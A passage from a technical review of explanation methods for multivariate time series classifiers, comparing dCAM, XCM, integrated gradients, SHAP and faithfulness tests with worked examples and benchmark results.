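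On 23 public datasets, an ordinary convolutional network averaged 75.8% accuracy and cCNN 70.1%. Accuracy fell much more on some of them, from 83% to 42% on Handwriting (three series, 26 classes) and from 96% to 80% on Libras (two series, 15 classes). On the racket strokes, however, cCNN did as well as the ordinary network (95% against 94%). The version built on ResNet, a deeper network with shortcuts between its layers, also came close to the ordinary ResNet (98% against 99%). A network can evidently tell the four strokes apart without comparing sensors, so a coach could use the simplest redesign for this task with almost no loss of accuracy.

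### MTEX-CNN and XCM

*Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Assaf and Schumann, 2019) describes a network that applies two kinds of filter in sequence. In the first stage, each filter covers a few time steps of one series. The network then merges the resulting feature maps into a single map that still has a row for every series. In the second stage, each filter covers all the rows. Applying Grad-CAM to the first stage gives a map with a row for each series, and applying it to the second gives one value per time step for all the series together.

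They used the network to predict which of six bands a solar plant's average output over four days would fall into, based on seven weather series and two series measured at the plant. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 87% for an ordinary network. When it correctly predicted very low output for one recording, the sensor map highlighted moments of low irradiance at the plant. This is plausible, but nobody knows the right map for such a recording.

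*MTEX-CNN* (2019), a fuller paper on the design, also reports that the network performed similarly when retrained on only the most highlighted features. Those features are therefore enough for the task, but the original network may have relied on others that carry the same information.

Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *XCM*, objected that the second stage of MTEX-CNN receives only what the first stage has kept. Their network applies both kinds of filter to the raw input in parallel. One branch produces a row for each sensor, and the other produces a single row for all the sensors combined, which gives seven rows for the racket strokes. Another layer of filters then covers all the rows together, followed by global average pooling.

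The parallel design improved accuracy. Among 11 classifiers on 30 datasets, XCM had an average rank of 2.3, compared with 5.0 for a variant with the stages in sequence and 7.2 for MTEX-CNN.

To test the maps, Fauvel and colleagues made 20 recordings, each with two series of 100 time steps. Both series were sine waves, but in one class a square signal replaced steps 60 to 80 of the first series. In the one recording whose maps they show, XCM's high values ran from step 63 to step 76 in the first series. The overlap with the true window, divided by the total span the two windows cover, was 0.65. For MTEX-CNN it was about 0.4.

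The sequential variant of XCM produced the same maps as XCM, so running the branches in parallel can't be what makes XCM's maps sharper than MTEX-CNN's. Fauvel and colleagues attribute the difference to padding, which adds values at the ends of each series so that feature maps keep the series' full length. MTEX-CNN's feature maps are shorter and have to be stretched to that length.

Both networks' maps also show heat on the second series at regular intervals, although that series was the same in both classes. Fauvel and colleagues consider this harmless because the pattern is uniform. The heat may be correct in a limited sense, since a network can add the same amount from the second series to every recording's score without using it to separate the classes.

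Grad-CAM's averaging is another possible cause. Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for all its rows, so it can highlight a sensor that the later layers do not use, just as it can highlight an unused position. XCM ends in global average pooling, but its maps come from the first layer of each branch, where Grad-CAM does not equal the class activation map.

A map with a row for each sensor can also be imprecise in time. On the racket strokes, XCM worked best with filters covering 80% of the recording, so each value in a sensor's row can depend on 24 of that sensor's 30 readings.

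A later design, *TSEM* (2022), adds a recurrent network, which processes the series step by step, to weight the time steps of the feature maps. It reportedly outperforms XCM.

### How dCAM recovers a sensor from shifted orders

dCAM, the main proposal of Boniol and colleagues, lets every filter cover all the sensors and then works out afterwards which sensor was responsible. It does so by changing the order of the sensors and observing how the map changes.

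The network's input is a cube made of $D$ copies of the recording. Each copy is a row of the cube, and the order of the sensors shifts by one place from row to row. For an accelerometer with axes x, y and z, the rows are xyz, yzx and zxy, so every sensor appears once in each place.

A first-layer filter has separate weights for each place and applies the same set of weights to every row. The rows then stay separate until global average pooling, so the class activation map has $D$ rows. Boniol and colleagues call the basic network dCNN. dResNet and dInceptionTime are the versions built on ResNet and InceptionTime, another network for time series.

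Each of the $D$ rows is an ordering of all the sensors, though, so a high value in the row xyz could be due to x being first, y being second, z being third, or some combination of these. The raw map still averages to the class score, apart from the bias, but it doesn't yet identify a sensor.

Suppose that at some time step the x axis has the value 3 and the other two axes are 0. Suppose also that the network has one filter, with weights 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third places, a class weight of 1 and no biases. The map value is then 2 × 3 = 6 for the row xyz, where x is first, 3 for zxy, where x is second, and 0 for yzx, where x is last.

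dCAM regroups these values by sensor and place:

| Sensor | In first place | In second place | In third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| z | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The y axis has a 6 in second place because y was second in the row xyz. All three sensors have the same three values in different orders, so a single cube can't separate them. This holds for any recording and any network of this kind, because each sensor occupies each place in exactly one row.

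The method therefore shuffles the sensors, builds a new cube from the new order, runs the trained network again, and averages the regrouped values. Three sensors have six orders, but shifting makes several of them equivalent, so there are only two different cubes. The second consists of xzy, zyx and yxz, with map values 6, 0 and 3. Averaging over both cubes gives:

| Sensor | In first place | In second place | In third place | Variance | dCAM value |
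|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| y | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| z | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The values for x are unchanged, because moving x always has the same effect. The values for y and z have moved closer together, because x occupied different places in the two cubes. dCAM measures this difference by the variance across places. It then multiplies the variance by the mean of all the regrouped values at that time step, here 3, which suppresses time steps where the whole map is low:

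$$\mathrm{dCAM}_d(t) = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\bar M_{d,p}(t)\big)\cdot \mu(t)$$

Here $\bar M_{d,p}(t)$ is the average map value at time $t$ of the rows with sensor $d$ in place $p$, and $\mu(t)$ is the mean over all sensors and places. (The published formula divides by $2D$ instead of $D^2$ to get this mean, which only rescales the map.)

The y and z axes still get a quarter as much heat as x, although both read zero. When y is in the first position, x can't be there, so y's position still affects the average. This effect shrinks with more sensors.

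Ten sensors have 3,628,800 orders, so Boniol and colleagues use a random sample of $k = 100$. If only one sensor affects the map, as here, the expected variance of any other sensor is the following fraction of the variance of that one:

$$\frac{1}{k} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\frac{1}{(D-1)^2}$$

With one order, the fraction is 100%, so all sensors look alike. With 100 orders, it is about 5% for six sensors and 2% for ten.

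### Where the variance rule goes wrong

Boniol and colleagues justify using the variance by reasoning that a sensor doesn't distinguish the classes if the map stays the same wherever that sensor is placed. If the map is unusually high or low when the sensor is in a particular place, they argue, the sensor must be responsible. They observed this pattern in their experiments but don't prove that it always holds, and there are small counterexamples.

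If the filter above had a weight of 1 for every place, every row would have the map value 3. The variance would then be zero for all sensors and dCAM would be blank, even though the score depends entirely on x. Trained filters rarely have exactly equal weights, but the heat on a sensor still depends on how much the weights differ between places, as well as on how much the sensor matters.

Combinations cause a more surprising error. Take the filter $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ from the earlier two-sensor example, add a third place with a weight of zero, and let x and y read 1 while z reads 0. The map value is 1 if x and y occupy the first two places and 0 otherwise, so both readings are necessary and z contributes nothing. Averaged over all six orders, the regrouped values are:

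| Sensor | In first place | In second place | In third place | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/18 |
| y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/18 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/9 |

The z axis gets four times as much heat as either of the sensors that matter. The map is highest when z is in third place, because x and y then fill the first two places, and the variance rule assigns this effect to z.

For a filter of this type that needs $m$ of the $D$ sensors together, an irrelevant sensor gets $(m/(D-m))^2$ times the heat of a necessary one. If two of four sensors are necessary, all four get equal heat. If two of ten are necessary, each irrelevant sensor gets a sixteenth of the heat of a necessary one. The error is worst when the class depends on more than half of the sensors. A real network has many filters, and their errors may partly cancel. Serramazza and colleagues found that dCAM ranked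 the hips first in their barbell recordings, although the hips were the least informative joints. That error may or may not have the same cause.

The formula also discards information from the raw map. A variance is never negative, so a sensor that lowers the class score can get the same dCAM value as one that raises it. Doubling all the map values quadruples the variance and doubles the mean, so dCAM, which is their product, becomes eight times larger. Its values don't add up to the class score, and comparing their size between two recordings makes little sense.

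Even when dCAM highlights the right two sensors, it doesn't show whether they mattered separately or only together, because both rows are bright in either case. Any method that only scores features individually has the same limitation.

### Patterns planted in known places

To test dCAM, Boniol and colleagues built recordings for which they knew the right answer. They joined random curves from one class of StarLightCurves, a dataset of star brightness measurements, into long series and then inserted short patterns from another class.

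In the Type 1 data, one class has no inserted patterns and the other has two, in two randomly chosen dimensions and at different times. Either pattern alone is enough to recognise the class. In the Type 2 data, both classes contain inserted patterns. The patterns occur at different times in one class, while two of them occur at the same time in the other, so recognising the class requires comparing dimensions.

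They scored each map by how well it ranked the input features. Going down the list from the hottest feature, precision is the share of features so far that belong to a planted pattern, and recall is the share of all planted features found so far. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and, for a random one, about equal to the share of planted features in the data. These are the results for ten dimensions:

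| Network and map | Type 1: accuracy | Type 1: map score | Type 2: accuracy | Type 2: map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary class activation map | 95% | 0.07 | 71% | 0.026 |
| cResNet, cCAM | 100% | 0.92 | 53% | 0.025 |
| MTEX-CNN, Grad-CAM | 99% | 0.40 | 58% | 0.15 |
| dCNN, dCAM | 100% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.26 |
| dResNet, dCAM | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.43 |
| dInceptionTime, dCAM | 100% | 0.21 | 93% | 0.10 |
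| Random map | – | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |

The ordinary map's score of 0.07 is not far below the best score such a map could get. An ordinary map has one row, which Boniol and colleagues copied to all ten dimensions for the comparison. Even if it marks exactly the right time steps, it marks ten input features at each of them, and only one belongs to the pattern. Precision is then 1/10 however far one goes down the list, and so is the area under the curve. With $D$ dimensions, a perfect time-only map scores about $1/D$ if one dimension holds the pattern at each marked time step. The Type 1 result therefore mostly confirms that the ordinary map has no separate rows for sensors, and doesn't show that the map was wrong about time.

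For Type 2 data, the limit is 0.1 if the patterns occur at different times and 0.2 if two coincide. The ordinary map's 0.026 is well below both, but its network classified only 71% of recordings correctly, so there was less for the map to show.

cCAM was by far the best on Type 1 data. The gap between its 0.92 and the 0.38 for dResNet is unlikely to come from blurring over time, since Boniol and colleagues used filters of the same lengths in both networks. (With these lengths, a map value can depend on 40 time steps.) Mixing the sensors and then separating them again seems to lose much of the precision. When each sensor can be judged alone, the more elaborate method is clearly worse.

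On Type 2 data the order reverses, because cResNet can't compare dimensions. MTEX-CNN has filters across all dimensions and could in principle learn the coincidence, but it reached only 58% accuracy. dResNet classified every recording correctly, and its map scored 0.43. That is about twenty times the random score and more than twice what any time-only map could reach, but still far from identifying the patterns cleanly.

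Someone with real data usually doesn't know which type it resembles, but training both networks gives a hint. If cResNet is about as accurate as dResNet, as it was on the racket strokes, its simpler map is probably the better choice. If it is much less accurate, the classes may depend on a combination of sensors, or on which sensor showed a pattern.

The data also suit dCAM's design unusually well. Because the patterns occur in random dimensions, it doesn't matter which sensor is which. An ordinary network has to learn the coincidence for 45 pairs of dimensions. In the cube, pairs that are equally far apart in the order are equivalent, so the network has only five cases to learn. That could explain why dResNet was so much more accurate than ResNet on Type 2 data. In real recordings, a pattern often means something only in a particular sensor, and treating the sensors as interchangeable is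 then a handicap.

*dCNN/dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022), a second article from the same year, also reports the spread of the scores. For dResNet on ten dimensions, the standard figure was 0.38 ± 0.12 on Type 1 data and 0.43 ± 0.09 on Type 2. For dInceptionTime on Type 1 data, it was 0.21 ± 0.24, so the quality of a single map is hard to predict.

### More than forty dimensions

Boniol and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 100 dimensions, and also with ShapesAll, a dataset of curves that describe outlines. These are the Type 2 results for dResNet:

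| Dimensions | StarLightCurves: accuracy | StarLightCurves: map score | ShapesAll: accuracy | ShapesAll: map score | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 58% | 0.05 | 72% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 59% | 0.003 | 61% | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 56% | 0.004 | 58% | 0.02 | 0.002 |

They describe dCAM's scores as relatively high below 60 dimensions, but dResNet's score on StarLightCurves had already collapsed at 40. At 60 dimensions, dInceptionTime still scored 0.46 on ShapesAll, with an accuracy of 72%. At 100 dimensions, all three networks classified at most 60% of the Type 2 recordings correctly, and no dCAM score exceeded 0.05.

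Most of this collapse occurs because the networks fail to learn. A network that is right 56% of the time on two equally common classes has learned little about the coincidence, so even a perfect explanation of that network wouldn't point to the planted patterns. The results at 60 and 100 dimensions are therefore weak evidence about the variance rule, but they do show that the network and map together often can't find combinations among many sensors. On the Type 1 version of StarLightCurves, where the networks stayed accurate, dResNet's map score also fell, from 0.38 at ten dimensions to 0.26 at 100, though it remained far above the random score.

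The approach doesn't necessarily fail when there are many sensors. Boniol and colleagues also applied dCAM to recordings from 76 sensors on a surgical robot, and their network classified every recording correctly.

For real data without planted patterns, they suggest using the share of shuffled orders for which the network still predicts the right class as a warning sign. A low share usually went with a poor map, but a high share was less informative, especially for networks with accuracies between 50% and 70%, some of which had a high share anyway. They recommend the measure for cases without labels, but without labels one can't tell which predictions are right, only whether they agree with each other.

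Computing the map also takes much more computation as the number of sensors grows. The cube for six sensors contains 36 series, and the cube for 100 sensors contains 10,000. Each explanation requires running the network on 100 such cubes, and Boniol and colleagues found that the number of orders needed for a good map rises with the number of dimensions. In their second article, they name the method's memory use as a limitation and point out that much of the cube is redundant.

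### Explaining a different network

cCNN, MTEX-CNN, XCM and dCNN can't add rows to the map of an ordinary network that is already in use. They all require training a new network, and the map then explains the new network, which can work differently from the ordinary one even if its accuracy is similar. For example, the ordinary network and cCNN recognised the racket strokes almost equally well, but only the ordinary network can respond to combinations of sensors.

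One can avoid the problem by using the redesigned network for the predictions too. On the 23 public datasets, this reduced average accuracy only slightly or not at all. dResNet reached 79.3%, compared with 76.6% for ResNet, and dCNN reached 77.0%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary convolutional network. Only dInceptionTime was less accurate than the network it replaced, with 72.3% compared with 73.5%.

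But the redesign removes some information. The score is an average over all the shifted orders, so it stays the same when every sensor moves along by one place, which for two sensors means swapping them. Boniol and colleagues warn against using the method when the classes differ in which sensor shows a pattern, for example when sensors at different locations record the same event. This may be why dCNN scored lower than the ordinary network on Handwriting (76% against 83%) and Libras (91% against 96%).

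## Tracing the class score back to single input features

Redesigning the network means training a new one, but several other methods keep the existing network and trace its class score back to the input. This gives every input feature its own attribution. For a racket stroke, it produces 180 numbers instead of the map's 30.

At the last layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and SHAP agree with the class activation map. With global average pooling and no class bias, each activation $A_k(i)$ adds $w_k^c A_k(i)/n$ to the score, and with a baseline of zero, all four methods would assign it that amount. They differ in how they trace the score back through the earlier layers, where the sensors merge and ReLUs make them interact.

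### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient times input, the simplest of these methods, multiplies each input feature by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that feature. For the two-sensor filter $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, both gradients are 1, so the readings (1, 1) get attributions of 1 and 1, and the readings (2, 0) get 2 and 0. In both cases the attributions add up to 2 although the score is 1, because the method ignores the bias of −1.

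Like Grad-CAM, the method also gives zero where the score has levelled off, even if removing the feature would lower the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

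The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, computing the gradients for all features at once at each point. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the filter's sum stays below zero for the first half. The gradient is therefore 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, which averages 0.5. Each reading has moved by 1, so each gets 0.5. On the line to (2, 0), the filter also switches on halfway, and the attributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0 × 0.5 = 0. These are the same as the Shapley values. Other baselines give other answers:

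| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attributions for (1, 1) | Attributions for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

For the readings (2, 0), the second sensor has no effect if 0 is its normal reading and a negative effect if 0 is unusually low. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The first four baselines in the table all have a score of zero, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the sensors.

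The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. But averaging over many paths, as Shapley values do, can also have this property. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Relevance propagation and SHAP

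Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, or relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and is connected to unit $j$ by the weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hj}}\,R_j$$

For the two-sensor filter, this rule assigns the sensors 0.5 and 0.5 when the readings are (1, 1), and 1 and 0 when they are (2, 0). The rule's many variants differ in how they treat biases and negative contributions.

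Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result depends on how a network carries out its computation. Their example has two networks with the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

For the readings (3, 1), both networks output 1. The basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second, because the bias enters at a different layer. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP also depends only on the function computed. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how this network reached its score.

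SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the network on partly masked inputs. One version averages over a random sample of feature orders. With 180 features, 100 orders take about 18,000 runs. Another version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model to the scores of randomly masked inputs. Both work with any classifier, whereas integrated gradients needs one with gradients.

Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A recording with half its readings set to zero contains sudden jumps, and the network's response to those jumps affects the attributions.

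### Fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM

In Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues produce sharp pictures by stretching the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes how the class score changes with each pixel, but passes back only positive gradients at every ReLU.

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. The stripes stand out because guided backpropagation highlights them for almost any class. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that it gives nearly identical maps for different classes. Nearly all the information about the class comes from the coarse map, which barely varies between neighbouring pixels, so the product doesn't show which pixels identified the cat.

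The two-sensor filter shows the same problem. For the readings (2, 0), the coarse value is 1 and both gradients are 1, so the product is 1 for each sensor. Yet the second reading is already zero, so setting it to zero would change nothing. The product is also not complete, so its values do not divide up the score.

### The right time step but the wrong sensors

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether such methods find the right sensors. (This group is separate from the two Ismail Fawaz groups above.) They generated 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 series of 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added a constant to a known set of input features for one class and subtracted it for the other.

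Researchers trained recurrent networks, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, whose filters slide along time and cover all series at once. They applied ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients and several forms of SHAP, to networks with more than 95% accuracy. The methods usually found the informative time steps, but within those steps they tended to highlight nearly all the series, informative or not. A map with 2,500 separate values could therefore be little more informative than a strip with one value per time step.

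The network mattered more than the attribution method. When Ismail and colleagues treated a recording as an image, with small filters sliding over both time and sensors, the maps separated informative from uninformative series much better. This may be partly because such filters do not merge all the sensors in the first layer, but Ismail and colleagues do not determine the exact mechanism.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, first masks each time step and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For time steps with a large effect, it then masks each sensor and measures the change again. It multiplies the two effects to get the final value. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, scored 0.344 and 0.288 on the same datasets.

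The second step of the algorithm, as printed, masks a sensor for the entire recording. The map is therefore a time profile multiplied by a sensor profile, so it cannot show that one sensor mattered early and another late.

### dCAM against SHAP

Serramazza and colleagues compared SHAP with dCAM, which shuffles the sensors to find which one a map value depends on. They used dCAM with dResNet, one of the networks designed for it, and SHAP with ROCKET, a classifier that feeds the outputs of many random filters into a linear model. They ran SHAP both on a single model of all the series joined end to end and on a separate model for each series. They also included the weights of a ridge classifier, a linear model that treats the readings as unordered inputs.

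Three of their datasets came from Ismail and colleagues' generator. Each recording had 20 series of 100 time steps, and the informative features were always steps 10 to 19 of the first ten series. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Method | Periodic data | Gaussian data | Autoregressive data | Time per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, one model per series | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 6.2 hours |
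| SHAP, joined series | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 3.5 hours |
| dCAM | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 50 minutes |
| Ridge weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | under a second |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

The ridge classifier also labeled every recording correctly, so the task can be solved without the order of the time steps or any combination of sensors. Serramazza and colleagues advise against using these datasets to judge explanations of time series.

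The test also disadvantages dCAM. SHAP scored segments of ten time steps, which matched the informative window, and half of the sensors carried the same shift. If a filter only adds up these shifts with a different weight for each place, dCAM gives all sensors equal heat, just as it does when a filter needs half of the sensors together. dCAM then can't tell the sensors apart, and would score only about 0.5 even if it located the window perfectly.

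Nobody knows the correct map for the recordings of jumps and barbell lifts, so Serramazza and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy three other classifiers lost. The scores run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best. On the lifts, SHAP with joined series scored 1.00, dCAM 0.33 and a random map 0.07. On the jumps, SHAP again scored 1.00, but the random map scored 0.99 and dCAM 0.39, so this test hardly distinguished SHAP from chance.

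Under this procedure, a map scores well if it finds features that are useful to other classifiers. The three classifiers included ROCKET, which SHAP had been used to explain, but not dResNet, the network to which dCAM had been applied. The result for the lifts is therefore some evidence that SHAP finds useful features, but weaker evidence that dCAM misrepresents dResNet. SHAP took 24 hours on the lifts, and dCAM took 15 minutes.

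In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, the same group used attributions to decide which sensors to keep. In their artificial data, 20 of 40 series could contain short waves, and the class depended on the sum of two waves' frequencies. They compared a baseline of zeros with a baseline that was the average of the typical recordings of each class.

Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with a baseline. Selection based on ablation kept 19 of the 20 informative series when the baseline was the average recording, but only 4 when it was zeros. Selection based on SHAP kept 9 with the average recording and 2 with zeros. None of these selections included an uninformative series. On four real datasets, however, ablation had slightly higher average accuracy with zeros (68.9%) than with the average recording (66.5%), so neither baseline is always better.

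*GRAIL* (2026) compares integrated gradients, gradient times input and KernelSHAP with methods designed for time series. Because how features are removed can also affect the evaluation, it scores each method twice, once with neutral replacement values and once with newly generated, realistic ones.

### How sensor studies use these methods in 2026

In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026) show how much an explanation can depend on its baseline. They put a model section of a wind turbine blade in a wind tunnel and sawed into the beam that supported it. Their network, a version of Wang and colleagues' design with global average pooling, estimated the damage from 37 pressure sensors over 150 time steps. A class activation map would have had 150 values, one per time step, whereas integrated gradients gave 5,550,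 one for each sensor at each step.

They tried three baselines: zero everywhere, each sensor's fluctuations without its mean, and each sensor's mean without its fluctuations. The formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline, so the second baseline measures the contribution of the means and the third measures that of the fluctuations.

With either of the first two baselines, the attributions concentrated at the front edge of the blade section, especially in sensors 14 to 16. With the third, they were smaller and scattered over more sensors. Franz and colleagues then tested the network on the baseline inputs themselves. Its accuracy fell to 17%, chance level for six classes, when the means were removed, but still reached about 50% at one blade angle and 62% at the other when only the means were kept.

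A new network trained only on the means reached 86.5% and 83.7%, while one trained only on the fluctuations reached 47.4% and 34.8%. The conclusion that pressure differences between sensors matter most is much more convincing with these checks than with the heatmaps alone.

*TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods. It computes integrated gradients and SHAP for a classifier of human activities, makes both maps non-negative, and takes the geometric mean of the two values for each feature. A feature then scores high only if both methods give it a high value. But this does not remove errors that the methods share. For example, with the baseline (0, 1) and the readings (1, 1), both methods give the first sensor all the credit.

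Rastogi and colleagues have a large language model write explanations based on the strongest regions. They then train a smaller model to produce similar explanations along with its own predictions. The smaller model computes no attributions, so its explanations imitate ones based on evidence about a different classifier.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even an exact attribution may not predict how the class score changes when a feature changes slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

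A model with one feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the reading 1, and compare

$$F(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(x) = \min(1.5x,\; 2 - x)$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reading, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But a slightly higher reading raises $F$ and lowers $G$. The function $\min(2x, 1)$ also gets an attribution of 1, although a slightly higher or lower reading doesn't change it.

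The theorem assumes that the model class can combine any local behaviour under study with simple bends elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks can, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, no test that uses only the feature's attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling them apart.

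This is a worst-case result, and attributions could be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. None of the datasets contained multivariate time series.

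An attribution can still be correct despite the theorem, as an attribution of 1 for $G$ is when it describes the difference between the reading and the baseline. The class activation map's guarantee about last-layer activations also still holds, because the score is a linear function of those activations and the theorem's assumption about rich models fails.

Gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes, and one can answer questions about larger changes by running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in a feature. To detect whether a change of up to $\delta$ can move the output by $\varepsilon$, Bilodeau and colleagues test $n$ random values and find a real effect with a probability of at least

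$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give 92%. For ten features that may change together, the estimated number of runs needed to exceed 90% is about 20,000.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for sensors that carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different sensors, so a ranking that is faithful to each network must change from one to the other. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable across such networks and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. This matters for someone who wants to know which sensor is important for the task, but a ranking for one fixed network can still be faithful.

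### Scoring combinations

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients can't show whether both of two readings were needed or either was enough, whereas an interaction score can.

The number of runs grows quickly, however. Scoring every pair of features in a racket stroke, with all other features at the baseline, takes 16,291 runs: one for the baseline, 180 for single features and 16,110 for pairs. A stroke also has 955,860 groups of three features, and the blade sensor data have more than 15 million pairs. A pair that matters only when a third feature is present would still get a score of zero, unless one repeats the calculation with other features switched on.

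Treating larger blocks as single features reduces the number of features and pairs. If each of the six series in a racket stroke has three segments, there are 18 blocks and 153 pairs. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) goes further by grouping sensors that depend on each other statistically. It divides each group's recording into blocks at the points where its behaviour changes, then estimates one Shapley value per block. On artificial data, the blocks overlapped with the planted patterns 24.4% better than the strongest alternative did.

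But Kim and Park form the groups from the data, not from the network. Two sensors can rise and fall together while the network only adds their effects, and two unrelated sensors can interact strongly in the network. A high score for a block therefore doesn't show whether its sensors mattered jointly or separately, or whether only one mattered.

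## Faithfulness tests that remove or restore parts of the input

Nobody can tell by eye whether a heatmap reflects what the network used. In Draelos and Carin's comparison, crowd workers found the less exact maps more focused on the object. The usual check is to change the parts of the input that the map highlights and run the network again. If the network relied on those parts, its confidence in the class should fall.

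### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two such tests in *RISE* (2018). The deletion test removes pixels in batches, from the highest map value to the lowest, and plots the model's probability for the class against the share of pixels removed. If the highest values mark the evidence for the class, the probability drops early, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a large area is good.

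Suppose we cut a recording into four blocks and remove them one at a time, from the highest map value to the lowest. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after the first removal and is 0.1 after each of the others, the area under the curve of probability against the fraction removed is about 0.23. If removing the blocks in reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is about 0.73.

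Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, applied both tests to a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. The network uses both average and max pooling and then several fully connected layers, so no proof guarantees that Grad-CAM is exact for it. They used 200 test images, with a blurred copy of each as the baseline:

| Order of the pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
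|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest destroyed the prediction much sooner than removing random ones. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. The result supports this, but the random order is a weak control. It removes scattered pixels, which leaves the hand partly visible, whereas the Grad-CAM order removes whole patches. Removing randomly placed patches, or using the map of a different photograph, would better show how much of the difference is due to the location Grad-CAM highlights.

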